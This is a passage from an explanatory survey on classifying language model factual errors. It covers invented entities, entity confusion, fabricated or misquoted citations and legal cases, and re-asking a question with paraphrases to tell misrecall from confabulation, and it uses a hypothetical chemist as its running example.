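The tester's references are Halvik's obituary and an encyclopedia entry on Teodor Halvig, the better-known chemist born in 1878. The biography contains twelve claims.

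| Label | Claims | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Industrial chemist; papers on dyes; worked for a textile firm; died in 1951; important contributions | 5 |
| Contradicted by the reference | The firm was in Ghent (it was in Lyon) | 1 |
| True of another entity | Born in 1878; patented a violet dye in 1911 | 2 |
| Unsupported | Kept bees; taught evening classes | 2 |
| Names a secondary entity that does not exist | Won the Oskelund Medal; the medal was for dye chemistry | 2 |

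A secondary entity is anything the answer names besides its subject, such as an employer or a prize. FActScore would report 5 of the 12 claims as supported, or 42 percent, and treat the other seven alike.

The finer labels narrow down what went wrong with each claim, but none of them proves that the model invented it. Ghent could be a misremembered Lyon or a guess at a city with a textile industry. The birth year also contradicts the obituary. Its match with Halvig's could be chance, but together with Halvig's patent it makes entity confusion much more likely. The claim about evening classes may be true but missing from the obituary. Even the medal could be a garbled version of a real prize with a similar name. A "supported" label doesn't mean that the model knew the fact either, since a textile firm is an easy guess for a dye chemist's employer.

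The order of the checks also affects the counts. A tester who looked only for contradictions would put the birth year in the second row and miss the hint of confusion. Establishing that the medal does not exist is even harder, for the same reasons that it is hard to confirm that a name is invented.

### Published categories for invented entities

Two published classifications separate made-up entities from wrong facts about real ones. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, define six kinds of error. An entity error is one that an annotator can correct by changing a single entity, such as the day in Lionel Messi's birth date. A relation error has a wrong verb or other connection. Two more kinds are sentences that the evidence contradicts entirely and subjective statements. The last two are invented and unverifiable statements.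 A statement counts as invented only if annotators can verify that its central entity, such as Messi's "famous airplane kick", doesn't exist. Otherwise it is classed as unverifiable.

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has eleven categories, four of them factual. A factual recall error is one wrong fact that introduces no new entity, such as the claim that Messi now plays for Barcelona. A factual inference error involves several facts, as when an answer confuses two people or periods. An example of a fabricated entity is the "Sapphire Lattice", an undersea crystal network that supposedly makes tropical water turquoise. Fictional attribution covers made-up information about real entities when reliable sources neither confirm nor directly refute that information.

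The false or unconfirmed claims about Halvik would fall into these categories roughly as follows.

| Claim | Mishra and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The firm was in Ghent | Entity | Factual recall error |
| Born in 1878 | Entity | Factual recall error or factual inference error |
| Kept bees | Unverifiable | Fictional attribution |
| Won the Oskelund Medal | Invented | Fabricated entity |

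Both classifications describe the text of the error, not its origin in the model. If the model had nothing stored about Halvik's employer, "Ghent" is a fabrication, but both teams would class it as an ordinary mistake. Xu and colleagues define a factual recall error as a failure to recall or access knowledge, but their annotators couldn't observe this. They instead checked whether the error involved a single fact and no invented entity. GPT-4o was told to insert the errors into correct answers, so the "recall errors" in the test set did not come from failed recall. Classifications that compare errors with training data, such as HALoGEN's, come closer to distinguishing misremembering from inventing.

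Mishra and colleagues had 20 students annotate answers from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models to 200 prompts, with two students for each answer. Entity errors made up 48.3 percent of all errors, and invented errors, which name something nonexistent, made up 14.1 percent. The share of fabricated details could be much higher than 14.1 percent. The two annotators agreed on whether there was an error for 75.1 percent of sentences, but agreed on its exact type for only 60.3 percent.

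Xu and colleagues report 80.56 percent agreement, but on an easier task. Their annotators saw an error with its intended category and judged whether it met the criteria, rather than choosing among eleven options. Even so, only 66.37 percent of the candidates passed without editing.

Automatic detectors' scores for catching invented entities vary widely. Mishra and colleagues trained FAVA, a detector that searches Wikipedia for evidence. Its F1 (precision and recall combined) on invented errors was 16.7 for one model's answers and 52.2 for another's. The researchers explain that showing something doesn't exist often takes an extensive search, while FAVA uses only five documents. The largest HAD detector scored 81.5 on fabricated entities without Wikipedia passages and 98.0 with them. On factual recall errors, its scores were only 35.9 and 37.8. *FRED* (2025) reports 93.6 on FAVA's invented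 category for a fine-tuned version of Phi-4, a small Microsoft model.

The tests differ in where the errors came from. GPT-4o produced the HAD errors when told to fabricate, and a name like "Sapphire Lattice" stands out. Mishra and colleagues collected errors that models made while trying to answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic errors cannot reproduce the variety of natural ones. A fine-tuned detector may also learn the style of a dataset's errors, so the score of 93.6 is weak evidence that the problem is solved for ordinary answers.

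### People who share a name

A false biography can get a perfect score when its claims are checked one at a time. Chiang and Lee (2024) give an example in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, an answer in which Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football figure with the same name. Each claim matches one of the two men's Wikipedia pages, so the answer gets a FActScore of 100 percent even though no such person existed.

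Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. They gave five models passages about the name and asked for a biography based on them. To score the answers, they used a modified measure called D-FActScore. It first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one individual, then links each group to the person who fits it best. If *S*ᵢ is the number of claims in group *i* that this person's page supports, then

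D-FActScore = (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + …) / *n*.

Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models. All figures are percentages.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 6.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 16.4 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 8.7 |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on the first measure but lower on the second. It copied more text from the passages, but was worse at distinguishing between the people. ChatGPT usually wrote separate biographies for the different people.

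The difference between the two scores estimates the share of details that are true of someone else, which is close to the label "true of another entity". For the Halvik biography, a checker that accepts any page in the reference would also count the two details taken from Halvig as supported and report 7 out of 12, or 58 percent. If the checker links the whole biography to Halvik, the score is 5 out of 12, or 42 percent.

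These results mainly show that the score can miss cases where a model mixes people up. They are weak evidence of how often models do this from memory, because Chiang and Lee supplied the passages. The original automatic checker avoids some of these errors by comparing claims only with the page of the person in the prompt, but then every label depends on having the right page. If a program links Halvik to the entry on Halvig, the checker still marks Halvik's true profession as supported, but it marks her real birth year as false and Halvig's as true.

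Grouping claims by person does not recover everything lost when an answer is split. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Japan has no mountain higher than Fuji. Both facts are true, but the causal link between them is nonsense, and no atomic claim contains it.

### When the reference is too thin

A detail's absence from a reference is good evidence of an error only if the reference would probably have included it. Wikipedia lists most of a film star's roles, so if it doesn't list a famous film, that is good evidence the star wasn't in it. But if it doesn't mention that a minor chemist taught evening classes, the claim could easily still be true.

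Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and that Wikipedia did not support. Three were true. One was that the campaigner Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, which appears in Google Books but not in her Wikipedia article. With a sample this small, the share of such claims that are true could plausibly be between about 2 and 27 percent.

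Even so, pages with little information cannot explain most of the fall in ChatGPT's score for rare people. If a tenth of the remaining 84 percent of claims were true, its score would rise from 16 percent to about 24 percent. At the top of the plausible range, the score would still be below 40 percent, compared with 80 percent for well-known people.

All these people have Wikipedia pages, but Halvik does not. A checker restricted to Wikipedia would therefore find no support for any claim in her biography and give a completely accurate answer a score of zero. A web search may find her obituary, but it may also return pages about Halvig. Searching more sources thus makes the checker less likely to reject true claims but more likely to check them against the wrong person. Chiang and Lee give the example of a doctoral student without a Wikipedia page, for whom the checker must establish whether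 a LinkedIn profile and several lists of publications belong to the same person before using any of them.

An "unsupported" claim about a little-known person is best treated as one that needs more research. A library catalogue may settle a claim about a publication, but perhaps only the person's family could settle one about a hobby.

### Vague claims and short answers

The claim that Halvik "made important contributions to her field" adds almost no information, but it counts as much toward the score as her birth year. A judge who has just read an admiring obituary will probably accept it. Without this claim, the biography would score 4 out of 11, or 36 percent. If the model kept it and added three similar claims, such as that she was hard-working, the score would be 8 out of 15, or 53 percent, with the same false details.

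Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because they tend to contain specific information, and they consider the method unsuitable for subjective text. Such text still appears in their sample. A claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had "donated money to various charities and organizations" counted as unsupported because his page doesn't mention it. A vague claim can therefore lower the score, depending on the page and how strict the judge is.

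A model can also raise its FActScore by writing less, since the measure has no penalty for omissions. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT 37. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims and the share of abstentions next to the score.

F1@K penalises short answers, which can be unfair when a model writes about an obscure person. *FactAlign* sets *K* at 100. A model that stated only the four specific facts about Halvik that the obituary supports would have perfect precision but a recall of 4 percent, for an F1@100 of 7.7 percent. The biography with seven false or unconfirmed claims would score higher, at 8.9 percent, because its one vague claim counts as a fifth supported fact. *FactAlign* also follows SAFE in telling the model to include as many details and examples as possible. That instruction is reasonable for a famous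 building, but it encourages the model to fabricate details about someone like Halvik.

### Mistakes by the judge

An automatic checker can get a model's overall score nearly right while mislabelling many individual claims, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Min and colleagues combined a small Llama model with a second method based on word probabilities. This checker gave ChatGPT a score of 58.7 percent, close to the human annotators' 58.3 percent, but its F1 for identifying unsupported claims was only 70.5. Using ChatGPT as the judge raised the F1 to 80.2, but the overall score was less accurate, at 65.1 percent, because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims. Sorting errors into invented and misremembered requires the individual labels to be right.

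In a sample of 30 mistakes by this ChatGPT judge, 70 percent occurred because the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence. For example, a judge may have to read the entire page to establish that an actor wasn't in a film. In another 17 percent, other passages led it to the wrong verdict.

The Llama judge accepted the false claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian even when given passages from Wikipedia, which describes him as a Canadian architect. Min and colleagues attribute this to an association between names and nationalities. A model with nothing stored about Oboh might well make the same guess. If the judge has learned the same associations as the model it grades, it is most likely to miss the most typical fabrications.

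More recent judges still disagree with people fairly often. OpenAI also used a web-connected judge to grade answers to prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and people who checked the same claims agreed with it 75 percent of the time. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the judge tended to catch more errors than the people had, so the judge was not necessarily wrong in the other 25 percent of cases.

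Some detectors look for signs of uncertainty in the model instead of checking its answer against a reference. *HalluEntity* presents a dataset that marks which entities in a long answer are hallucinated, and uses it to test such detectors on 17 models. Detectors based on individual token probabilities flagged too many entities. Those that took context into account did better, but still not well.

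### One researcher grades his own biographies

*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) avoids relying on a thin reference by having a person check answers about himself. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, asked models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false facts in each answer. He reports testing 29 models, although his full list has 33. Thirteen of those made no errors, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Grok 4 made nine and GPT-OSS 20B at least ten.

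His knowledge nearly eliminates the category of unsupported claims. Grok 4 gave photography as one of his interests. No encyclopedia could refute that, but he can. Other errors fit the finer labels well:

- Some contradict the record. Two models gave his birth year as 1978 instead of 1981.
- Some are true of other people. DeepSeek-V3.1 credited him with RepairThemAll, a tool that his former students built without him.
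- Some name things that don't exist, such as the "Software Improvement Technology research group" from Gemini 3 Pro.

Grok 3 credited him with a tool called AstOrGen, which doesn't exist. He did write a tool called Astor, so the name probably contains part of a fact the model had stored. If we labeled claims only by whether the thing they name exists, we would group this one with pure inventions.

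The wrong dates for his doctorate also suggest misrecall. He received it in 2008, and the five models he lists with a wrong year all gave 2007 or 2009. Blind guesses would probably be more scattered. But models trained on similar text don't guess independently, and a reader of his publication list could estimate the year quite closely. Even someone who knows the correct year can't tell from these answers what the models had stored.

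The error counts do not account for the length of each answer. The longest answer was eight times as long as the shortest, which came from GPT-5 nano, one of the thirteen models without errors. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, made two errors and Gemini 3 Pro made four, but this does not show that Gemma learned more about him. Qwen3-235B returned a statement that no widely recognised figure had his name, instead of a biography.

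Monperrus also tested five models as judges. Each received a biography and a master list of the false facts he had found across all the models, and had to identify which ones appeared in that biography. F1 ranged from 0.29 for GPT-4o mini to 0.93 for Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-5.2 at 0.74 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.81. Gemini 3 Pro was right about 99 percent of the errors it flagged and found 87.5 percent of those present. This matching task is much easier than fact-checking because the judge doesn't need to know or look up anything about the subject. As he notes, the judge cannot find an error that isn't already on the list. Gemini 3 Pro made four errors of its own about the same person, so skill at matching does not prevent a model from making false claims.

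One subject and one prompt can't support a general ranking of models. Monperrus describes himself as representative of people who are not widely known, but a professional researcher leaves far more public text than most people. He also has no known namesakes, so the test doesn't cover shared names. His paper lists the true answers beside the false ones, and later models may train on it. A larger version would need many people willing to check their own biographies, including people with common names and little text about them online.

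## Invented references and misquoted real ones

It may be impossible to find out whether Teodora Halvik, the minor dye chemist, kept bees. Checking whether she wrote a particular paper is much easier, because libraries and publishers catalogue papers and books. Court decisions can be checked in a similar way, because courts publish them in numbered volumes. A tester can look up a model's reference to see whether the work exists, then compare the title, authors, year, journal and page numbers with the catalogue record to see which details are correct.

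A model could hardly give a paper's correct title and authors with the wrong page numbers unless it had stored some information about the paper, but it can usually cite a nonexistent paper without any. Invention is therefore easier to tell from misremembering in references than in most biographical details, although neither an invented reference nor a misquoted one directly shows what the model had stored.

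### Matching a reference field by field

Some references have an identifier, usually a DOI or a number from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or instead of publishing them in a journal. A tester can start by looking up the identifier to see which work it belongs to. But a model can attach a wrong identifier to a real paper, so the tester also has to search for the title.

Titles in references often differ slightly from the catalogue, so programs score their similarity instead of requiring an exact match. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, use the formula

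similarity = 1 − *d* / *L*

where *d* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one title into the other, and *L* is the length of the longer title. Identical titles score 1. If no title in their databases scores at least 0.9, they treat the reference as possibly nonexistent and search for it by hand.

Once a title matches, the tester compares the authors, year, venue (the journal, conference or publisher) and page numbers. The tester labels a reference real and correct if everything matches, real with errors if the title and authors match or nearly match but some detail is wrong, and nonexistent if no search finds such a work.

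Suppose Halvik published "Fading of Madder in Sunlight" in 1923. A model attributes "Fading of Madder in Daylight" to her, with the right journal and year but the wrong pages. Turning "Sunlight" into "Daylight" takes three substitutions and the title has 28 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 3/28, or 0.893. With a threshold of 0.90, a program finds no match and labels the reference nonexistent. With a threshold of 0.85, it finds Halvik's paper and labels the reference real with errors. The threshold therefore determines whether the same answer looks like fabrication or misrecall.

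Lowering the threshold further can produce false matches. "Fading of Indigo in Sunlight", a paper nobody wrote, is five substitutions away from the real title and scores 0.82, so a threshold of 0.80 would match it to the madder paper. Each substitution lowers the score less in a longer title. In a title of 100 characters, three substitutions still leave a score of 0.97. These effects are a good reason to use a program only to find candidates, as Sakai and colleagues do.

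### Two rates with two denominators

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, set an early example for this kind of scoring. In April 2023 they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on the same 42 topics, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge, and asked for at least five scholarly sources in each. They searched for all 636 references in Google Scholar, PubMed, WorldCat and other databases. They counted a reference as real if they found a work whose title and authors matched or nearly matched. Before calling a reference fabricated, they also looked through the relevant journal issue.

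| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of references | 222 | 414 |
| Fabricated, as a share of all references | 55% | 18% |
| With substantive errors, as a share of real references | 43% | 24% |
| Real and without such errors, as a share of all references | 26% | 62% |

The last row follows from the others. The two error rates should stay separate because they point to different failures and have different denominators, so adding them would not give a meaningful rate.

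In GPT-4's references to real works, numbers were wrong more often than words, with 16 percent giving the wrong year and 3 percent the wrong title. The scoring rule partly explains this, since a reference with a badly wrong title would have matched no real work and counted as fabricated. For older works, the wrong year was often the year someone had posted the work online, so the model may have recalled that date instead of the publication date. A wrong page number may instead be invented, if the model had stored only the title and authors.

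Most fabricated references contained something real. Only 2 percent of the fabricated articles named a journal that doesn't exist. Book chapters had the highest fabrication rate. GPT-4 fabricated 70 percent of the 23 chapters it cited, but 8 percent of the 126 books. One GPT-3.5 review included a note that its entries were samples and not actual sources, which is closer to an abstention than to a false claim.

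### Later models and published papers

With newer models, wrong details about real works can be a larger problem than invented references. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* used questions based on guidelines for orthopaedic surgeons and checked seven fields in each reference, including the paper's number in PubMed, a medical database. ChatGPT-5 fabricated 195 of 2,736 references, or 7.1 percent, but fewer than half of all its references were right in all seven fields, so more than 42 percent must have cited real works with something wrong or missing. Walters and Wilder used a less strict test that did not check PubMed numbers, so the two error rates are not comparable.

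Fabrication rates also vary widely by topic. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o wrote reviews of mental health research and fabricated 35 of 176 references. It fabricated 6 percent of references for major depression, 28 percent for binge eating disorder and 29 percent for body dysmorphic disorder. Researchers have written far more about depression, so the model has probably stored more real papers on it.

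Other studies check published papers for false references that the authors did not catch. Sakai and colleagues examined 17,842 papers from three series of computational linguistics conferences. They found that 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025 each contained at least one hallucinated reference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) uses data from GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection tools. GPTZero found 100 fabricated references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

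Such counts don't show how often any particular model fabricates, because nobody knows which references came from a model or whether it could search. An author can also copy a false reference from a database. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent paper listed in Google Scholar, and more than one published paper has cited it. A model later trained on those papers could repeat the false reference without having invented it.

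*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates the number of hallucinated references, without labelling individual ones, by counting references that match nothing in the databases and subtracting the number expected. Its estimate for August 2025 is 0.27 percent of references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, or about one in 370. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a review of detection tools, reports a far lower figure from a *Lancet* study by Topaz and colleagues, who found 4,046 fabricated references among about 125.6 million in biomedical papers from 2023 to early 2026, or one in 31,000.

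The difference in dates can explain part of this gap, but the difference in methods probably matters more. An excess of unmatched references can also reflect other changes that made references harder to match, while a count of individual fabrications leaves out any that the checkers missed or gave the benefit of the doubt.

Studies also disagree about what to call a reference with errors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, is among the strictest in its use of "hallucinated". Cohen and Yagel (2026), in *Did you cite your sources?*, apply the word to fabricated, inaccurate and incomplete references. The "Daylight" reference, which has one wrong word in the title and the wrong page numbers, would get the following labels.

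| Source | Rule | Label for the "Daylight" reference |
|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | Real if title and authors match or nearly match | Real, with errors |
| Sakai and colleagues | Hallucinated if no work is found, or if at least two key fields of the closest work do not match | Hallucinated, if "Daylight" counts as a mismatch |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | Hallucinated only if repeated searches find no such work and the details are verifiably false | Not hallucinated |
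| Fan and colleagues | Fails if any stated field is wrong | Failed reference |
| Cohen and Yagel | Hallucinated if fabricated, inaccurate or incomplete | Hallucinated |

### Real sources that do not support the claim

A reference can be correct in every detail and still mislead if the work doesn't contain what the model attributes to it. The main part of *HalluHard* tests for this. Fan and colleagues had models answer questions about law, research and medicine over three turns of conversation and cite a source for each factual claim. A judge model searches the web, reads the full source where it can, and checks both the reference and the claim. In one example, a model correctly cites the SimpleQA paper but claims that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

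A claim counts as hallucinated if either check fails. Subtracting the reference failure rate from the published hallucination rate therefore gives the share of claims whose reference passed but whose source doesn't support them. The table gives the results for research questions, in percent.

| Model | Reference failed | Reference passed, claim unsupported | Unsupported, of claims whose reference passed |
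|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 | 66 |
| The same, with web search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 74 |
| The same, with web search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 24 |

Search eliminated most of the failed references. But for GPT-5.2, the share of all claims that cited a real source that didn't support them hardly changed. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. They also suggest that a paper's title appears in many places on the web, while its detailed content appears only in the full text. If so, a closed-book model has often stored the title but not the findings, and a false account of those findings is a fabrication about a real work.

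A reference can fail even when the work exists. The judge rejected a real article because the model gave its pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. The 28.1 percent for GPT-5.2 therefore includes both invented works and small mistakes, which Fan and colleagues don't report separately. The content check also fails claims that are only partly supported. On about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators 97 percent of the time about references and 88 percent about content.

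False references also sometimes persist within a conversation. GPT-5.2, run without thinking, gave 166 incorrect references in its first answers, and 34 of them reappeared in later turns. The model can see its earlier answers, so a repeated reference is not evidence that it had stored the work.

### Invented cases and misdescribed ones

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, mention two early incidents that show the same distinction in law. A Manhattan lawyer faced sanctions for submitting a brief with fictional cases from ChatGPT, an error that a search for the case names exposes. ChatGPT also attributed a dissent to Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Obergefell v. Hodges*. She did not dissent in that case, but the case is real, so a search for its name does not expose the error.

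American court cases have an identifier that works like a DOI. The citation of *Brown v. Board of Education* is 347 U.S. 483, meaning page 483 of volume 347 of the *U.S. Reports*, which contain the Supreme Court's decisions. Dahl and colleagues sampled 5,000 real cases from each level of the federal courts and questioned four models from 2023 about them. In a separate test, they asked whether invented cases were real.

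When the prompt included no sample answers, GPT-4 denied the existence of 17 percent of the real district court cases and accepted 7 percent of the invented ones. GPT-3.5 denied almost no real cases but accepted 97 percent of the invented ones. GPT-4 therefore seems to distinguish real cases from invented ones, although Dahl and colleagues conclude that it is simply biased toward denying that any case exists. A model with only that bias would deny real and invented cases equally often. On d′, a signal detection measure of how well a model separates the two, GPT-4 scores about 2.4 and GPT-3.5 about 1.2. However, invented names such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong* may have been easy to spot.

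GPT-4 did much worse on details of the real cases. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered wrongly, again with no sample answers in the prompt.

| Question | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0 | 49 | 83 |
| What is its citation? | 62 | 73 | 61 |
| Who wrote the majority opinion? | 80 | 95 | 92 |

The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the question included the citation, and "U.S." in a citation identifies the Supreme Court. The 61 percent for district court citations is also misleading, because GPT-4 declined to answer another 39 percent of those questions. It got only 0.4 percent right, compared with 28 percent for the Supreme Court.

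These errors all concern real cases, but they are not necessarily misrecalls. When asked who wrote an opinion, the models overused certain names, such as Justice Story for Llama 2 and Justice McLean for PaLM 2, an older Google model. A model that gives the same name for many unrelated cases is probably supplying a typical answer because it has none stored, rather than misremembering each case separately.

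Dahl and colleagues also asked about dissents by real judges who had not dissented, as in the *Obergefell* incident. GPT-4 accepted the false premise in 69 percent of the Supreme Court questions. Llama 2 never did, but often because it denied that the case or the justice existed. The scoring counted these denials as successes, although they were also false.

*HalluHard* offers newer evidence on law, with models from late 2025. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 with thinking had a hallucination rate of 33.5 percent, or 35.6 percent with web search. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 44.8 percent, or 33.0 percent with web search. Fan and colleagues give only combined rates for law, so the figures don't separate invented cases from misdescribed real ones. Misdescriptions are also harder for the judge to catch. It accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks that a model attributed to a real decision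 about the name "Fish-Fri", but a human annotator found no such rule in the decision.

### Gaps and mismatches in the catalogue

Failing to find a reference in a catalogue is weak evidence that the work doesn't exist. The program that Sakai and colleagues used flagged at least one reference in 2,950 papers, but they confirmed a hallucinated one in only 295 of them. They confirmed one in 5 percent of the papers with a single flagged reference, 61 percent of those with four, and all ten of those with nine or more. Errors in reading and matching references rarely affect several in the same paper, while authors who include one invented reference may well include others.

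Some false alarms come from incorrectly recorded titles. Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, lists a real paper as "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural", leaving out the last three words, "language generation tasks". The shortened title scores only 0.70 against the full one, well below the score of the invented indigo paper against Halvik's. Gaps in court records can also cause false alarms. The judge in *HalluHard* rejected a citation of *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a real appeals case, because it found the decision online but could not confirm the volume and page.

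A work may also have more than one correct record. Authors often post a preprint and publish the paper a year or two later, sometimes with a different title or an extra author. A reference that gives the preprint's year and the journal's page numbers matches neither record, although both details are true of the same work. A checker has to look up both versions before marking either detail wrong.

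Very recent works may be missing from databases that have not indexed them yet. GPTZero's staff checked for such delays, and for archival sources, before confirming that a reference was fabricated. The problem is smaller in closed-book tests, where a model can only recall papers that appeared before its training data ended. A catalogue compiled a year or more after that date should include most of the recent ones.

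### References stitched together from several works

Some false references are made mostly of true details from different works. Sakai and colleagues found a reference to a nonexistent paper called "AI for language learning", credited to three real researchers and placed in a 2022 volume of a real journal. The link leads to a different paper, about processing text without first dividing it into words.

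Suppose Teodor Halvig, the better-known chemist, wrote "Violet Dyes from Coal Tar". A model cites that title but names T. Halvik as the author and gives the journal, year and pages of Halvik's paper on madder. A checker who searches by title will find Halvig's paper and mark nearly every other detail wrong, while one who searches by journal and pages will find Halvik's paper and mark the title wrong. Walters and Wilder's rule might accept the reference as Halvig's, since the two surnames differ by only one letter.

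This reference matches no real work, but the model apparently had information about two papers, so the error is closer to entity confusion. Calling the reference nonexistent would suggest that the model had nothing stored. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), which classifies fabricated references by severity, notes that detecting some of them may require comparing several fields for inconsistencies.

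A valid identifier in a fabricated reference doesn't prove that the model combined details from real papers. In the GPT-4o study of mental health research, 33 fabricated references had DOIs, 21 of which led to real but unrelated articles. The model may have memorized those DOIs, but many DOIs follow regular patterns, so an invented one can match a real article by chance. Sakai and colleagues found a false reference with the arXiv number 2402.12345, which belongs to an unrelated paper. The digits look more like a placeholder than a number the model remembered from that paper.

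A checker could keep more evidence by recording which real work each field matches instead of giving the whole reference one label. A well-known journal or a common surname fits thousands of works and is easy to guess, but an unusual title combined with another paper's exact page numbers would be strong evidence that the model had stored something about both papers.

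## Re-asking a question to find out whether the model knew the answer

A wrong page number in an otherwise correct reference suggests that the model had stored something about the paper. Most wrong answers contain no such clue, but a tester can get more evidence by rewording the question and asking it again. If the new wording adds no information and the model now answers correctly, it had probably stored the fact and misremembered it the first time. If no wording produces the right answer, the model may have stored nothing relevant.

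Testers re-ask a question to find out whether the model has information about an entity. They must already know that the entity exists and what the true answer is.

### Three labels for a wrong answer

Kim and colleagues turn this idea into a set of definitions. For each question, they start with an original prompt and add a set of test conditions. Each condition combines a paraphrase, an instruction about how to answer, and a sampling setting, which controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. Every reply is correct, expresses uncertainty, or commits to a wrong answer. If the reply to the original prompt is correct, the question needs no further label. Otherwise it gets exactly one of three:

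- *Semantic illusion*: the model answers correctly under at least one condition.
- *Expressed uncertainty*: the model never answers correctly, and expresses uncertainty under at least one condition.
- *Confabulation*: the model commits to a wrong answer under every condition, including the original prompt.

A question counts as a semantic illusion if the model answers it correctly at least once, whatever its other replies were. Taken literally, this rule covers a question to which the model first replied "I don't know" and later gave the right answer. Kim and colleagues count every semantic illusion as a hallucination, so their count would include cases in which the model never said anything false.

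The paper groups hedged guesses with expressed uncertainty, but the working rule in its appendix requires an explicit refusal or a self-reported confidence of zero.

The test doesn't guarantee that a semantic illusion is a misrecall, because the model may have reached the correct answer by luck and not from stored knowledge. It also doesn't guarantee that a confabulation is a fabrication, because the model may have stored something relevant to the question.

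### One question in ten wordings

Suppose a tester asks three models what year the chemist Teodora Halvik was born, and all three answer "1878". The correct year is 1887. The tester then tries ten paraphrases of the question.

| Paraphrase | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the birth year of the chemist Teodora Halvik? | 1878 | 1878 | 1881 |
| When was the chemist Teodora Halvik born? | 1878 | 1878 | 1890 |
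| The chemist Teodora Halvik was born in which year? | 1887 | 1878 | 1878 |
| Which year was the chemist Teodora Halvik born in? | 1878 | 1878 | 1885 |
| State the year in which the chemist Teodora Halvik was born. | 1878 | 1878 | 1893 |
| What was the chemist Teodora Halvik's year of birth? | 1878 | 1878 | 1876 |
| Give the birth year of the chemist Teodora Halvik. | 1887 | 1878 | 1881 |
| In which year did the life of the chemist Teodora Halvik begin? | 1878 | 1878 | 1869 |
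| Name the year of the chemist Teodora Halvik's birth. | 1878 | 1878 | 1888 |
| Can you tell me what year the chemist Teodora Halvik was born? | 1878 | 1878 | I don't know |

Model 1's error is a semantic illusion, because two of the paraphrases produced the right year. Model 2's error is a confabulation. Model 3 gets the label "expressed uncertainty" because of its last reply, although it had already given eight different years without hedging.

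The paraphrases must not add information that helps the model answer. "Was Halvik born in 1878 or 1887?" contains the answer, and "the chemist who died in 1951 aged 64" lets the model calculate the birth year. Even calling Halvik "the dye chemist" would add a detail that might help the model recall the right obituary.

Kim and colleagues generated their paraphrases with AI tools and checked them for hints. They also calculated

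ΔI = log P(*A* | *V*) − log P(*A* | *Q*)

where P(*A* | *Q*) is the probability that the model gives to the right answer *A* after the original question *Q*, and P(*A* | *V*) is the same probability after the paraphrase *V*. A hint would make ΔI positive. The values centred near zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations, so the paraphrases did not generally give the answer away.

### How the errors divide

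Kim and colleagues tested two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on short-answer questions from SimpleQA and from TriviaQA, an older trivia dataset. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each question and combined them with five sampling settings and three instructions to give only the answer, for 450 combinations per question. A second version of the test added a fourth instruction: "Give the most likely factual answer. If uncertain, say: I don't know."

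The table shows the percentage of questions under each of the three labels, among those the models failed to answer correctly at first. Each question had ten paraphrases.

| Label | Answer-only instructions | With "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62 | 64 |
| Confabulation | 36 | 4 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2 | 32 |

The extra instruction nearly eliminated confabulation but hardly changed how often the models could find the answer. The share of these questions that the models never answered correctly was 38 percent without the instruction and 36 percent with it.

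Most semantic illusions were hard to correct by rephrasing. For the median one, Gemma answered about five of the 30 paraphrases correctly (17 percent) and Llama about four (13 percent). A user who rephrased the question once or twice would usually get another wrong answer.

About ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as all 30. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was about 0.8. The sampling settings also had little effect on the labels. Llama gave identically worded replies across settings only 34 percent of the time, but its labels agreed 85 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend about ten paraphrases, with little or no randomness in sampling. They also advise plotting how the labels change as the number of paraphrases grows, since a different set of questions might need more.

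### Detecting and correcting the errors

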